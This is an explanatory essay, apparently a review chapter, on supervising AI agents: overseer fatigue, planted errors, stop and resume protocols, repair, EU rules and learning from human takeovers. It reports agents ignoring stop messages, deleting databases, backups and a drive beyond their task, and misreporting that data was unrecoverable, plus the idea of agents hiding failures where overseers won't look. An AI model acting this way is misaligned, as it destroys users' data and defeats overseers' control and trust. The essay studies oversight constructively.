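All of these aids require a supervisor who is able and willing to use them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that agents gradually make supervisors less able or willing to use such aids.

They argue that the user has to judge whether each of the agent's actions is accurate and safe while also pursuing her own goal. Because the agent produces text faster than she can read it, she falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that its plan accurately describes what it will do, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

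Next, she loses practice, as plant operators do in Bainbridge's account. When an agent does the work, people no longer do the searching, doubting and comparing that teach them to recognise bad work. Experts may lose their skills, as the Polish endoscopists apparently did, and beginners may never acquire them. When the agent seldom needs help, the user has even less reason to stay engaged.

Finally, developers often use people's approvals in training as evidence that a system did well. An alert user might withhold approval from a doubtful plan, but a tired one approves it because it reads smoothly. A system trained on the tired user's approvals may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next user even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict which parts of its work its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those parts.

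The first step is well supported. In the trace studies, attentive people with no other work to do still missed nearly half of the errors. The evidence for the second step comes mostly from other activities, including medicine and essay writing, and from users' complaints that supervising an agent is dull. Mitchell and colleagues report no study that measured what share of errors the same people caught before and after months of supervising agents. In Dissanayake's small experiment, experience with agents had no measurable effect on how many silent defects people fixed.

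The paper presents the training loop as a hypothesis, but its parts are plausible. If people who receive AI advice tend to repeat the model's mistakes, a developer who trains on their judgements will reward some of those mistakes.

One objection Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns documents to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. This makes supervising an agent harder, but people may still be able to learn it. Feedback seemed to help Dissanayake's participants, but people at work seldom find out which errors they have missed.

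Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but they point out that a tired user has to read the explanation too, and that it may increase her trust without good reason. The final trace study supports their concern, since its better tool made people more confident but no better at catching errors.

The third objection is that well-aligned systems, which reliably do what people want, won't need vigilant supervisors. The paper answers that nobody has demonstrated such a system. It also argues that training on user preferences can't be relied on to produce one, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical.

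### Planted errors, training and rest

Mitchell and colleagues propose more than 20 remedies. Some are software features, such as making the user verify a consequential action before it runs, and others are steps an employer can take, such as having results approved by someone who doesn't profit from them. They argue for these measures but don't test any of them.

*Planted errors* are mistakes that the employer inserts into an agent's output to see whether the supervisor notices. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of luggage, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research on using this to measure screeners' performance. A supervisor who misses a planted error might get a break, a different task or more training.

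Planting a known number of errors in an agent's work would make it possible to calculate the share a supervisor catches, which logs of interruptions don't allow because the total number of mistakes is unknown. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Narrowing this to within ten percentage points either way would take about 90 planted errors. The result applies only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, and the software has to remove each planted error before it does any harm.

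Regularly planting errors might also raise the catch rate by making errors less rare. But if rarity mainly makes people reluctant to report a target, as Wolfe's group found, planting errors could also make them more likely to object to correct actions. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command and Dissanayake's silent defects show that researchers can plant errors in agents' work. Neither study tested whether continued planting improves supervision, and no other study appears to have done so for agents.

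Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results in performance reviews. That would give supervisors a strong incentive to get good at spotting planted errors, which isn't the same as spotting real ones.

*Training on known failures* teaches people what kinds of mistake to expect and how to distinguish fluent output from correct output. The closest evidence is again that Dissanayake's participants improved after seeing their own mistakes. However, the later defects were similar to the earlier ones, since all of them broke a written requirement. No controlled trial seems to have tested a training course for people who supervise agents. Parasuraman and Manzey doubt that training can prevent automation bias, which is a reason to run such a trial before relying on training.

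*Judging first* has been tested in more experiments, with conflicting results. Mitchell and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that making people think before they accept advice can reduce overreliance, though users may like such systems less. But in the heart-sound trial, people who judged first rejected fewer wrong recommendations. Shi and colleagues list the technique among those still to be tested in their setting.

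This method also needs adapting for agents, because a user who does the whole task first doesn't need an agent. The user could instead write down a few facts that the result must match. For example, someone buying museum tickets might note the date, the number of tickets and the most she will pay, then compare these with the order summary before reading anything the agent has written about it.

*Limits on workload* address reviewers' lack of time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents produce more than people can review "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before any failure reveals it. In the final trace study, people took nearly four minutes to judge one finished answer with the ordinary trace. At that pace, a reviewer working without breaks could check about 15 answers an hour, and a few agents working in parallel could easily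 produce more. With the improved interface, the reviewer could check about one more answer an hour.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long or high-stakes runs. They argue that breaks and rotation have an advantage over most other remedies because neither depends on a tired person noticing her fatigue. They cite laboratory research on vigilance and rules on pilots' working hours, but this evidence doesn't establish how long someone can supervise an agent, or how many agents at once. An employer could find out by planting errors at different points in a shift and recording when people start to miss more of them.

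## Stopping the system, correcting it and handing control back

To correct the error she had found, the woman with the museum tickets pressed pause, changed the date and pressed resume. For this to work, the software had to stop an agent that might have been halfway through an action, keep it from interfering while she made the change, and restart it on a page that no longer matched its records.

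### Five states

A *protocol* is a set of rules about which messages two parties exchange and what each does on receiving one. A protocol for correction needs five states. While the agent is *running*, it chooses and carries out actions. It is *stopping* from when the user signals it to stop until none of its actions can still take effect. While the *human is in control*, only the user acts. While the agent is *resuming*, it takes in what the user has changed but does not act yet. Once the run has *ended*, neither the user nor the agent continues it.

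| Change of state | Message that causes it | What the agent needs | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running to stopping | The user's signal | Which of its jobs the signal covers | A sign that the signal arrived |
| Stopping to human in control | The software's report that nothing more will run | A record of the action it was carrying out | Which actions finished and which may have |
| Human in control to resuming | The user's word to continue | What she changed, and preferably why | Whether anything expired while she worked |
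| Resuming to running | The agent's revised plan | A fresh reading of the page or files | What the agent will do next |
| Any state to ended | A cancellation, or the end of the task | Which jobs to close | What remains unfinished |

A design with only a pause and a resume button leaves out the stopping state, which can cost the user money. Suppose the agent clicked "pay" just before the woman pressed pause. The screen shows "paused" while the museum charges her card, so she changes the date and pays again. A separate stopping state could keep her from editing the order until the museum replied, or at least warn her that a payment was in progress.

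Three research systems handle the change of control differently. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that Guo's 20 participants later used. Before each action, the extension highlights the button or field that the agent is about to use, explains why, and waits for up to five seconds. The action starts only if the user doesn't object in that time.

*Beyond Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents MOBIMEM, a system for phone agents that users can interrupt by sending a pause command or by touching the screen in a way that conflicts with the agent's planned action. The software then suspends the run and saves the state of the screen, the unfinished plan and the history of actions. With a conflicting touch, the user objects and corrects the agent in one movement. The touch must conflict with the planned action because a user who scrolls down to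 read something hasn't objected to anything.

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, also hands over control of the browser as soon as the user acts in it. She sees a notice that she is in control and should tell the agent about any changes. According to the description of the user that Mozannar and colleagues wrote for the lead agent, however, she shares the browser but can't write or run code, so she can correct the agent's programs only by telling it what to change.

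### What each signal costs and conveys

A user can object to an agent's work in at least seven ways.

| Signal | What it costs the user | What it tells the system |
|---|---|---|
| Flag for later | A click | This step looks wrong, but carry on |
| Pause | A click, and the time the agent stands idle | Wait and keep the plan |
| Stop | A click, and any work that is lost | Abandon the run |
| Veto of one action | A decision before the action runs | Don't do this, though the rest may be fine |
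| Edit to the plan | Reading the plan and rewriting a step | Which step to change, and to what |
| Instruction in words | Composing a message, perhaps in a hurry | What is wrong and why, if the model understands it |
| Takeover | Doing the work | The right action, but not the reason for it |

A takeover can convey much more information than a veto. Suppose the museum's calendar offers 30 dates and the system has no information about which one the woman wants. If she vetoes the 15th, 29 dates remain, but if she clicks the 14th herself, only one does. Information theory measures a message by how far it narrows the possibilities, so the veto conveys log₂(30/29), or about 0.05 bits, and the takeover conveys log₂(30), or about 4.9 bits.

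The agent can't tell from her click why she chose the 14th. She may want that date in particular or just the cheapest Saturday, and the agent will need to know which if the 14th is full. The most useful correction is therefore often for the user to take over and briefly explain why.

A veto also has the drawback of covering only one action. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that users authorise whole tasks, while permission systems check one operation at a time. A run could have 47 approved operations and still end in a disaster that nobody approved. Similarly, a user who vetoes one bad operation hasn't told the agent to stop pursuing the goal that led to it.

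CowPilot's five-second window makes it easy to veto an action, but the action goes ahead if the user does nothing, even if she wasn't looking. An approval prompt waits for an answer. In tests of CowPilot, the stronger of two agents took about 6.4 steps per task, so the user spent up to about 32 seconds per task looking at proposed actions.

Editing the plan is the easiest way to correct a misunderstanding, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. In Magentic-UI, the plan is a list of plain-language steps, which the user can rewrite and must accept before the run begins. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a laptop charger. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer's site officially sells it, so she can change one line and avoid a long search. Editing the plan for the museum tickets would have helped less, because the step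 "choose the date" is correct even if the agent then clicks the wrong date.

Flagging an action for later works for mistakes that can wait, such as an ugly heading in a draft, but not for a payment. CowPilot can record the user's judgement of each step, and a designer could use these judgements to build a list for the user to review at the end.

Even good signals don't help if users can't find them. In its guidance for designers of AI products, Microsoft warns that people may not realise they can correct a system, or may not know how. It adds that correcting a system repeatedly can be more work for users than doing the task themselves, in which case they should be able to switch the feature off.

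### A stop command that didn't work

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. It ran on a Mac mini, and she sent it instructions from her phone through a chat app. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to.

According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software condenses a long history to make room for more. Yue believes her instruction to wait was lost then.

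The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post about it and described her screenshots, in which she asks the agent what it is doing while it runs one command after another. One command was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě*, a Czech report, gives three of her messages: "do not do that", "stop, don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," Yue wrote, and she had to run to the computer to end the program.

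Someone replied to Yue's post that sending "stop" alone would have aborted the run, and that she would have had to repeat it if several tasks were waiting. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) noted that she had tried several variations but never the bare word. It also said the whole story might have been invented, since the evidence consists of Yue's own posts and screenshots.

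OpenClaw's *chat commands and stopping* now lists 20 English phrases that abort a run when a user sends one as a separate message. The list includes all three phrases Yue sent, ignoring punctuation and capitals. The developers probably added some of them later, because an unofficial copy of the program's code has a change called *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*. The current list would have helped Yue, but a frightened user may type a phrase that isn't on it, such as "stop deleting my emails".

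It is unclear how much she lost. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) say in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. But the command in the screenshot refers to the trash, and mail programs usually let people restore emails from there for some weeks.

### What a stop has to guarantee

Yue's messages failed because the system apparently treated them as conversation. Wang and colleagues note more generally that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions, so it can still break the prohibition. A stop therefore needs a channel outside the agent's reasoning. The signal should go to the program that runs the model and carries out its commands, and work whether or not the model reads it. A large red button does this better than any list of phrases, because nobody has to remember what to type.

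The longer a stop takes to work, the less damage it prevents. If an agent takes v actions per second, the stop takes effect t seconds after the user objects, and q queued actions still run, the agent takes about v·t + q more actions after the objection. If an agent deletes five emails a second, a button that works within a second limits the further loss to about five emails, while a user who needs a minute to reach a button in another room loses about 300.

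Stopping an agent doesn't cancel the commands it has already sent. If a mail server has accepted an instruction to trash 200 emails, it may keep trashing them after the agent's program ends. The stop mechanism must then also cancel the command at the server, if the server allows it.

A stop needs *priority over queued work* because of the q in the formula. If it waits behind ten queued deletions, all ten happen before it takes effect. In OpenClaw, the command "/stop" aborts the current run and clears the follow-up tasks waiting in the same session, but it does not stop the batch already in progress. After a prompt stop, an agent that deletes emails in batches of 20 can delete at most 20 more. An agent that deletes them one at a time can delete at most one more, though it works more slowly. Designers could reasonably let agents read in large batches and delete in small ones.

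Stopping instantly is sometimes worse than carrying on for a moment. If an agent replaces a document by deleting the old version and then writing the new one, a stop between those two operations leaves the user with neither. Similarly, a car on a motorway shouldn't stop dead in its lane, and a robot shouldn't drop what it is holding. Each kind of action therefore needs a *safe stopping point*, with a rule about whether to finish the action, reverse it or freeze.

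Databases solve part of this problem with *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the user stops the agent halfway through a transaction, the database discards the changes made so far. But a transaction normally covers only one database. No transaction covers the museum's booking system, the woman's bank and her calendar together, so stopping the agent can leave her with a charge on her card and no tickets.

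An agent may be doing several things at once, so a stop also needs to halt all of them. In one test of MOBIMEM, a user wanted to compare prices in two shopping apps and share the result. The system searched both shops and opened the chat app at the same time, which cut the task from 48.3 to 29.8 seconds. A user who saw a mistake in one shop would have needed a stop that also halted the other search and the message.

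According to OpenClaw's documentation, stopping a run also cancels the sub-agents it started, and any that those started, but leaves unrelated runs alone. This is a sensible default for a user who knows which run is at fault. A user who sees emails disappearing from her inbox probably doesn't know, so she also needs a command that stops everything. Background programs need particular care because they can keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped. A stop can also leave work half-finished. For example, if it reaches the sub-agent collecting prices but misses the one writing the message to a friend, the friend may receive a price comparison with one shop missing.

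Finally, the user needs *confirmation*. OpenClaw's "/stop" command replies with the number of sub-agents that it stopped. This helps, but the reply doesn't show what the sub-agents had already done. A more useful reply would list the actions that finished, the ones that never started and the ones whose result is unknown. Some unknown results are unavoidable. If the agent has sent a payment and the museum hasn't answered, the software can't determine whether the payment went through. It should report the result as unknown and check the order before anyone pays again. Some payment services accept a unique number with each request, so that repeating the request doesn't charge the card twice.

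### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these guarantees legal duties, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stop the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias.

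These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by area, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Huang objects that Article 14 requires effective oversight without specifying whether it should apply to single operations, whole tasks or outcomes. A company could let a reviewer reverse individual outputs without showing her their combined effect. The requirement that a system stop in a safe state is more specific and would rule out a stop that leaves a document half replaced. But an agent that buys museum tickets or sorts a private inbox would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act would have given Yue no right to a working stop button.

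### Failed stops on record

Wang and colleagues collected 695 incidents in which something went wrong between people and an AI system, and sorted them into 12 types of failure. Five of the types concern correction. An incident could belong to several types, so the same incident can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
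| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 42 | 22 | 20 |

In 453 of the 695 incidents, the system had "lower autonomy", meaning that a person took part in each of its contributions, as with a chatbot. Only the other 242 involved "higher autonomy", meaning that the system made and carried out decisions itself.

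In the largest group in the table, nobody noticed the error before it affected something else. At lower autonomy, this was mostly because the output looked correct. For example, Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government with invented academic references, and a stop button would not have helped because an outside academic found them only after publication.

In the 60 incidents without a timely intervention, someone could see the failure but had no real chance to prevent its effect. Nearly all of them happened at higher autonomy, where they make up 22% of the incidents. In one, a coding agent doing a routine task at a company called PocketOS took about nine seconds to delete the company's live database and all the backups stored with it. It used an access token issued for managing web domains that also allowed it to delete data. An attentive engineer with a perfect stop button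 might have been too late to save any of the data, but a token limited to managing domains would have prevented the deletion.

The 42 cases of failed intervention are more mixed. They include Yue's inbox and an Australian telephone company's software that kept sending out technicians in error while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the software wouldn't have recalled the technicians already on the road. But 25 of the 42 cases come from lower-autonomy systems, such as companion chatbots that continued making sexual advances after users told them to stop. Those users objected in conversation, so the incidents provide little evidence about stop buttons.

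These counts come from an incomplete sample. Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records in two public collections of AI incidents, using product names, a tag for agents, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates and kept 695. They then checked a random 280 of the records their search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, although all 23 fit the existing types of failure.

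The collections also depend largely on news reports. Journalists seldom write about an agent that stopped when its user told it to, so nobody can calculate from these incidents how often stops fail. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about frequency. The incidents show that each kind of failure happens, and designers can use them as test cases for a stop.

### Repairing what the agent did

Stopping the agent leaves its mistake in place. The simplest remedy is to save a copy of the earlier state, called a *checkpoint*, and return to it with an *undo* command. Programmers have long worked this way.

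A checkpoint helps only if the agent can't destroy it. PocketOS had backups, but the agent deleted them with the database. In another case from the taxonomy, Google's coding agent Antigravity was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but erased an entire drive. The command it used bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers can't add undo afterwards, because reversing an action depends on what the action left intact. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which operations the agent may use, for example by letting it move files to the bin but not erase them.

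Returning to a checkpoint can also undo too much. If the agent made 20 good edits after one bad one, restoring the copy from before the mistake discards all 21. In a shared document, it may also discard changes a colleague has made since then. Saving a checkpoint before every action lets users remove a single change, unless later changes depend on it.

The contents of a checkpoint also matter. Magentic-UI regularly saves the internal state of its agents so that a user can return to an interrupted session. This saved state includes the agents' records but not the museum's. If the software restarted the ticket agent from a copy made before the payment, the agent would have no record of paying and might buy the tickets again.

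When nobody can restore the earlier state, a *compensating action* may bring it closer. A refund compensates for a payment, and a correction compensates for a misleading email. Suppose the agent has taken steps T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₖ, and each has a compensating action C. To repair the run, the software or the user works backwards:

Cₖ, Cₖ₋₁, …, C₁.

Undoing the steps in reverse order matters because later steps often rely on earlier ones. If the ticket agent bought tickets for the 15th, put the visit in the woman's calendar and emailed her friend, the repair starts with a second email, before the friend books a train. The woman then deletes the calendar entry and asks the museum for a refund. She may still lose a booking fee, and her friend has already read the first email.

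Some steps have no adequate compensation. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. That member had never dealt with the agent and had no way to object. An agent should leave such steps until last, when the user has had the most time to find earlier mistakes.

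For some of these steps, software can create time by *delaying the effect*. An email program might hold each message for a minute after the agent presses send, and cancel it if the user objects. The delay is worthwhile if

e·h(H)·L > c(H),

where e is the share of actions that are wrong, h(H) is the share of wrong actions that the user catches within the holding time H, L is the loss avoided by catching one, and c(H) is the cost of holding an action that long. With invented numbers, suppose 2% of the emails are wrong, the user catches 30% of the wrong ones within a minute, and each would otherwise waste 30 minutes. Holding every email for a minute then saves an average of 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds, per email. That is a bargain for a message that nobody is waiting for, but perhaps not for a reply in a live chat. The delay also does nothing unless something draws the user's attention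 to the email during that minute.

Users shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them whether repair is possible. Huang describes an entrepreneur whose coding agent, made by Replit, deleted 1,206 records of business executives. When he asked whether he could get the data back, the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't. A user who believed it might have started again and overwritten the recoverable data.

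### Handing control back

When the woman presses resume, the agent's records are out of date. Its last screenshot shows the 15th, and its plan may include a step based on that date, so the agent has to *re-read the current state* before it does anything else.

CowPilot does this partly by logging the user's clicks, typing and page changes while she is in control. These logs are full of irrelevant movements, so a language model cleans them up and translates them into the types of action the agent uses, such as "click" or "type", with a short description of each. When the agent resumes, her actions appear in the same history as its own. This prevents it from repeating a step she has already done, although a mistake in the translation could make the history wrong.

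Magentic-UI's agents see the same browser as the user, so they can read the new date on the page. If the page doesn't show a change, she has to describe it in the message that resumes the run. If she changes the date and then leaves the page, the agent may not be able to tell what she did.

MOBIMEM saves time by replaying actions from earlier tasks without querying the model again. Before each replay, it searches the current screen for an element with the same identifier, type and text, and queries the model for a new action if it finds none. Liu and colleagues built this check for replay, but an agent could also apply it to its remaining steps after a takeover. The check would detect that a button is missing, but not that a button still on the screen now buys the wrong item.

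The agent must also *keep the correction*. Yue's instruction disappeared when the software condensed the conversation, and any correction that exists only in the conversation can disappear the same way. In Dokme's tests, agents sometimes undid a correction that the software had just applied. Huang attributes the Replit and OpenClaw failures to interfaces that didn't treat the user's constraint as lasting. The software could store "the date is Saturday the 14th" separately from the conversation and compare it with the order before allowing any payment. This works well for dates and prices, which a program can check, but less well for a request to make a letter friendlier.

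Then the agent has to *revise its plan*, because one correction can affect several later steps. A new date may change the entry time, the price and the train. In Magentic-UI, the lead agent checks before each new instruction whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. It needs the user's approval to change the plan. If the user has already changed the date herself, the agent should then move on instead of choosing a date again. Showing her the next step before it runs would also let her find out at once whether the agent has understood the correction.

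There is little evidence on how well agents continue after a correction. Liu and colleagues measured how accurately MOBIMEM remembers a user's preferences and how much time it saves, but not how it handles interruptions. Replaying earlier actions made some tasks up to nine times faster on a phone, which left the person supervising less time to object. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI without a user on several sets of tasks. With GPT-4o, it completed 72.2% of the tasks in one set, WebVoyager, which indicates how often the system needs help but not how well it uses that help.

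CowPilot's results are more informative. Three of its designers acted as users on 27 web tasks, with both a stronger and a weaker model.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Completed, with the agent taking the last step | Steps by the person, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 52% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a person | 81% | 5% | 4.2 |
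| Person alone | 89% | – | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, a person who took about one step per task nearly doubled the agent's success rate. Together they completed more tasks than people working alone, but the difference was fewer than two tasks in 27, and the users knew the system better than anyone else would. With the weaker model, people completed fewer tasks than they did alone, although they took fewer than half as many steps.

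Huq and colleagues present the 52% as a sign that the agent can finish the task after getting help. But GPT-4o finished 48% of the tasks when it worked alone, so help raised that share by only four percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement came from tasks in which the person took the last step. That step may sometimes have been trivial, such as marking a task as complete. Even so, the figures show that people can rescue a failing run with very little work, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent can use a correction to finish the task itself.

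## How systems learn from human interventions

An agent corrected during one task may repeat the mistake in the next unless someone trains it on the correction. When the woman with the museum tickets changes the 15th to the 14th, she fixes that order, but the agent may misread the same calendar next month. Researchers have mostly studied such training with robots and self-driving cars, because a person can take the controls and a computer can record every movement.

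### Why demonstrations are not enough

The simplest way to train a policy from human behaviour is *behavioural cloning*. A person performs the task many times, and the policy learns to predict her action in each situation. This works while the policy stays in situations like those she demonstrated. But a small mistake can lead it into a situation she never demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another.

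*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that if a policy trained to imitate an expert errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters, it can make up to T²·ε mistakes on average over T steps. With an error rate of 1% and a 50-step task, that limit is 25 mistakes per run. The policy would average half a mistake per run if errors did not affect later steps, and about 11 if it got every step wrong after its first error.

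One policy trained on expert demonstrations to play the video game Super Mario Bros. often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed how to get away from one. More demonstrations of the same kind don't solve the problem. In a kart-racing game, extra laps by a human driver didn't improve the policy because nearly all the laps were alike.

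Their solution is *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation". The policy performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action she would have taken. The researchers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain the policy on all of it and repeat. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off the track.

DAgger also has a better guarantee. The extra loss from using the policy instead of the expert grows roughly as u·T·ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert acts from then on. When an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small, and doubling the task length only about doubles the extra loss.

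However, people find it hard to supply the labels. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out that a robot receiving 20 commands a second goes through 600 situations in half a minute. Someone would have to estimate the right arm movement for each one from a recording, without feeling how the arm responds.

Labelling during the run is hardly easier. If the steering wheel isn't connected to the car, a driver can't see the effect of her last movement, so she can't adjust the next one. Some versions of DAgger switch control between the person and the policy at random, which can feel like a delay in the steering. People tend to overcorrect for that, and the policy learns the overcorrections.

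### HG-DAgger

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, addressed this by giving the expert full control whenever she wants it. Their method is *human-gated*, meaning that the person decides when to take over, whereas in a *robot-gated* method the machine decides. It works as follows:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the researchers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy drives while the expert watches.
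3. When she judges that the car has entered an unsafe state, she takes over, steers it back to safety and returns control.
4. The software stores her actions during the takeover and discards the policy's actions.
5. The researchers retrain the policy on all the stored data and go back to step 2.

The takeovers also show when the policy is likely to need help. The policy consists of several neural networks, each of which proposes a steering angle and a speed. The networks tend to agree in situations that resemble the training data and to disagree elsewhere. If v₁ is the variance of the proposed steering angles and v₂ the variance of the proposed speeds, the policy's *doubt* is

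√(v₁² + v₂²).

The software records the doubt each time the expert takes over. It sets the safety threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values, so after 40 takeovers it would use the last ten. Kelly and colleagues left out the earlier values because they came from less-trained policies.

They tested the threshold by starting the trained policy in similar simulated situations on either side of it. The policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started with doubt below the threshold and 7.5 when it started above. Doubt therefore predicts risk fairly well, but it can't reveal an error on which all the networks agree, so a person has to catch those errors unprompted.

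The driving task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning. DAgger got worse in some later rounds, perhaps because the policy was in control more often by then, which lowered the quality of the driver's labels.

The researchers also tested the policies in a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger and cloned policies each had one collision, but the DAgger policy left the road once and the cloned policy six times. The published rates imply that the DAgger and cloned policies drove only about a kilometre each, and Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for more testing. They also warn against using HG-DAgger where an expert can't recognise danger and react quickly.

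### Five ways to use the same takeover

HG-DAgger uses only the person's actions, but a recording of a takeover also includes the robot's actions before and after it. Suppose a robot is loading a pod into a coffee machine, which takes ten steps. It approaches well in steps 1 to 3 but tilts the pod in steps 4 and 5. A person takes over for steps 6 to 8, straightens the pod and inserts it. The robot then closes the lid in steps 9 and 10.

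Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far the policy's actions are from the target actions in the data. For HG-DAgger, a simple loss is the sum of ‖π(s) − a‖² over steps 6 to 8, where s is the situation, a is the person's action and π(s) is the action the policy would choose. The other seven steps do not affect this loss.

*Intervention-weighted regression*, by Mandlekar and colleagues, also uses the robot's own steps. Its loss is

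(average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over the person's steps) + (average of ‖π(s) − a‖² over the robot's steps).

The person's three steps together count as much as the robot's seven, so each of her steps has 7/3 (about 2.3) times the weight of one of the robot's. Keeping the robot's steps prevents the policy from changing so much between rounds that it starts to fail in new places. Her steps get extra weight because people usually take over where a task demands precision. But the policy also learns to imitate steps 4 and 5, in which the robot tilted the pod.

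*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes *Sirius*, a system that treats the steps just before a human takeover as evidence of error and excludes them from training. Each step contributes −w·log π(a|s) to the loss, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. The weight w is the share of training that a type of step should have, divided by its actual share of the data. The person's corrections should make up half of training, the steps just before a takeover none, and the original demonstrations the same share as in the data. The robot's other steps make up the rest.

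Sirius normally drops the 15 steps before a takeover. If it dropped two in the coffee example, and the data contained no demonstrations, the person's steps would have a weight of 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7. Steps 4 and 5 would have a weight of 0, and the robot's other steps a weight of 1. Sirius therefore stops the policy from copying the tilt but doesn't discourage it.

*Expert intervention learning*, by Spencer and colleagues, treats the absence of intervention as mild approval. If the person lets a step pass, it was probably good enough, though not necessarily the best. A simple way to express this is to learn a cost c(s,a) for each action and set a limit B on the acceptable cost. The loss is max(0, c − B) for each step that the person let pass and max(0, B − c) for step 5, which prompted the takeover. For steps 6 to 8, a further term gives the person's actions a lower cost than the alternatives.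 Mandlekar and colleagues note that the method requires a fixed list of possible actions and had been demonstrated only in driving.

*RLIF*, short for "reinforcement learning via intervention feedback" (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), learns from when a person intervenes. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions and learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. *RLIF* gives a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ. If the person intervenes right after step 5 and γ = 0.9, the total reward is −1 counted from step 5, −0.9 from step 4 and about −0.66 from step 1. Early steps therefore also have negative totals until the policy learns which of them could have avoided the takeover.

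| Method | Steps 1–3 (good approach) | Step 4 (tilting) | Step 5 (tilting) | Steps 6–8 (person) | Steps 9–10 (closing the lid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore | Imitate | Ignore |
| Intervention-weighted regression | Imitate, weight 1 | Imitate, weight 1 | Imitate, weight 1 | Imitate, weight 2.3 | Imitate, weight 1 |
| Sirius | Imitate, weight 1 | Ignore | Ignore | Imitate, weight 1.7 | Imitate, weight 1 |
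| Expert intervention learning | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Better than the alternatives | Acceptable |
| RLIF | Reward 0 | Reward 0 | Reward −1 | Reward 0 | Reward 0 |

Only RLIF can work well when the person's correction is poor. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that imitates her learns to brake hard at the last moment, whereas one trained with RLIF can learn to avoid the situation that made her brake.

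### What RLIF assumes about the person

RLIF does need people to step in at sensible times. Luo and colleagues assume that a person compares the policy's action with the one she would take, and intervenes when the policy's is worse by more than a margin δ. If Q(s,a) is her estimate of how well things will go after action a, then

the probability of intervening is β if Q(s, her action) > Q(s, the policy's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

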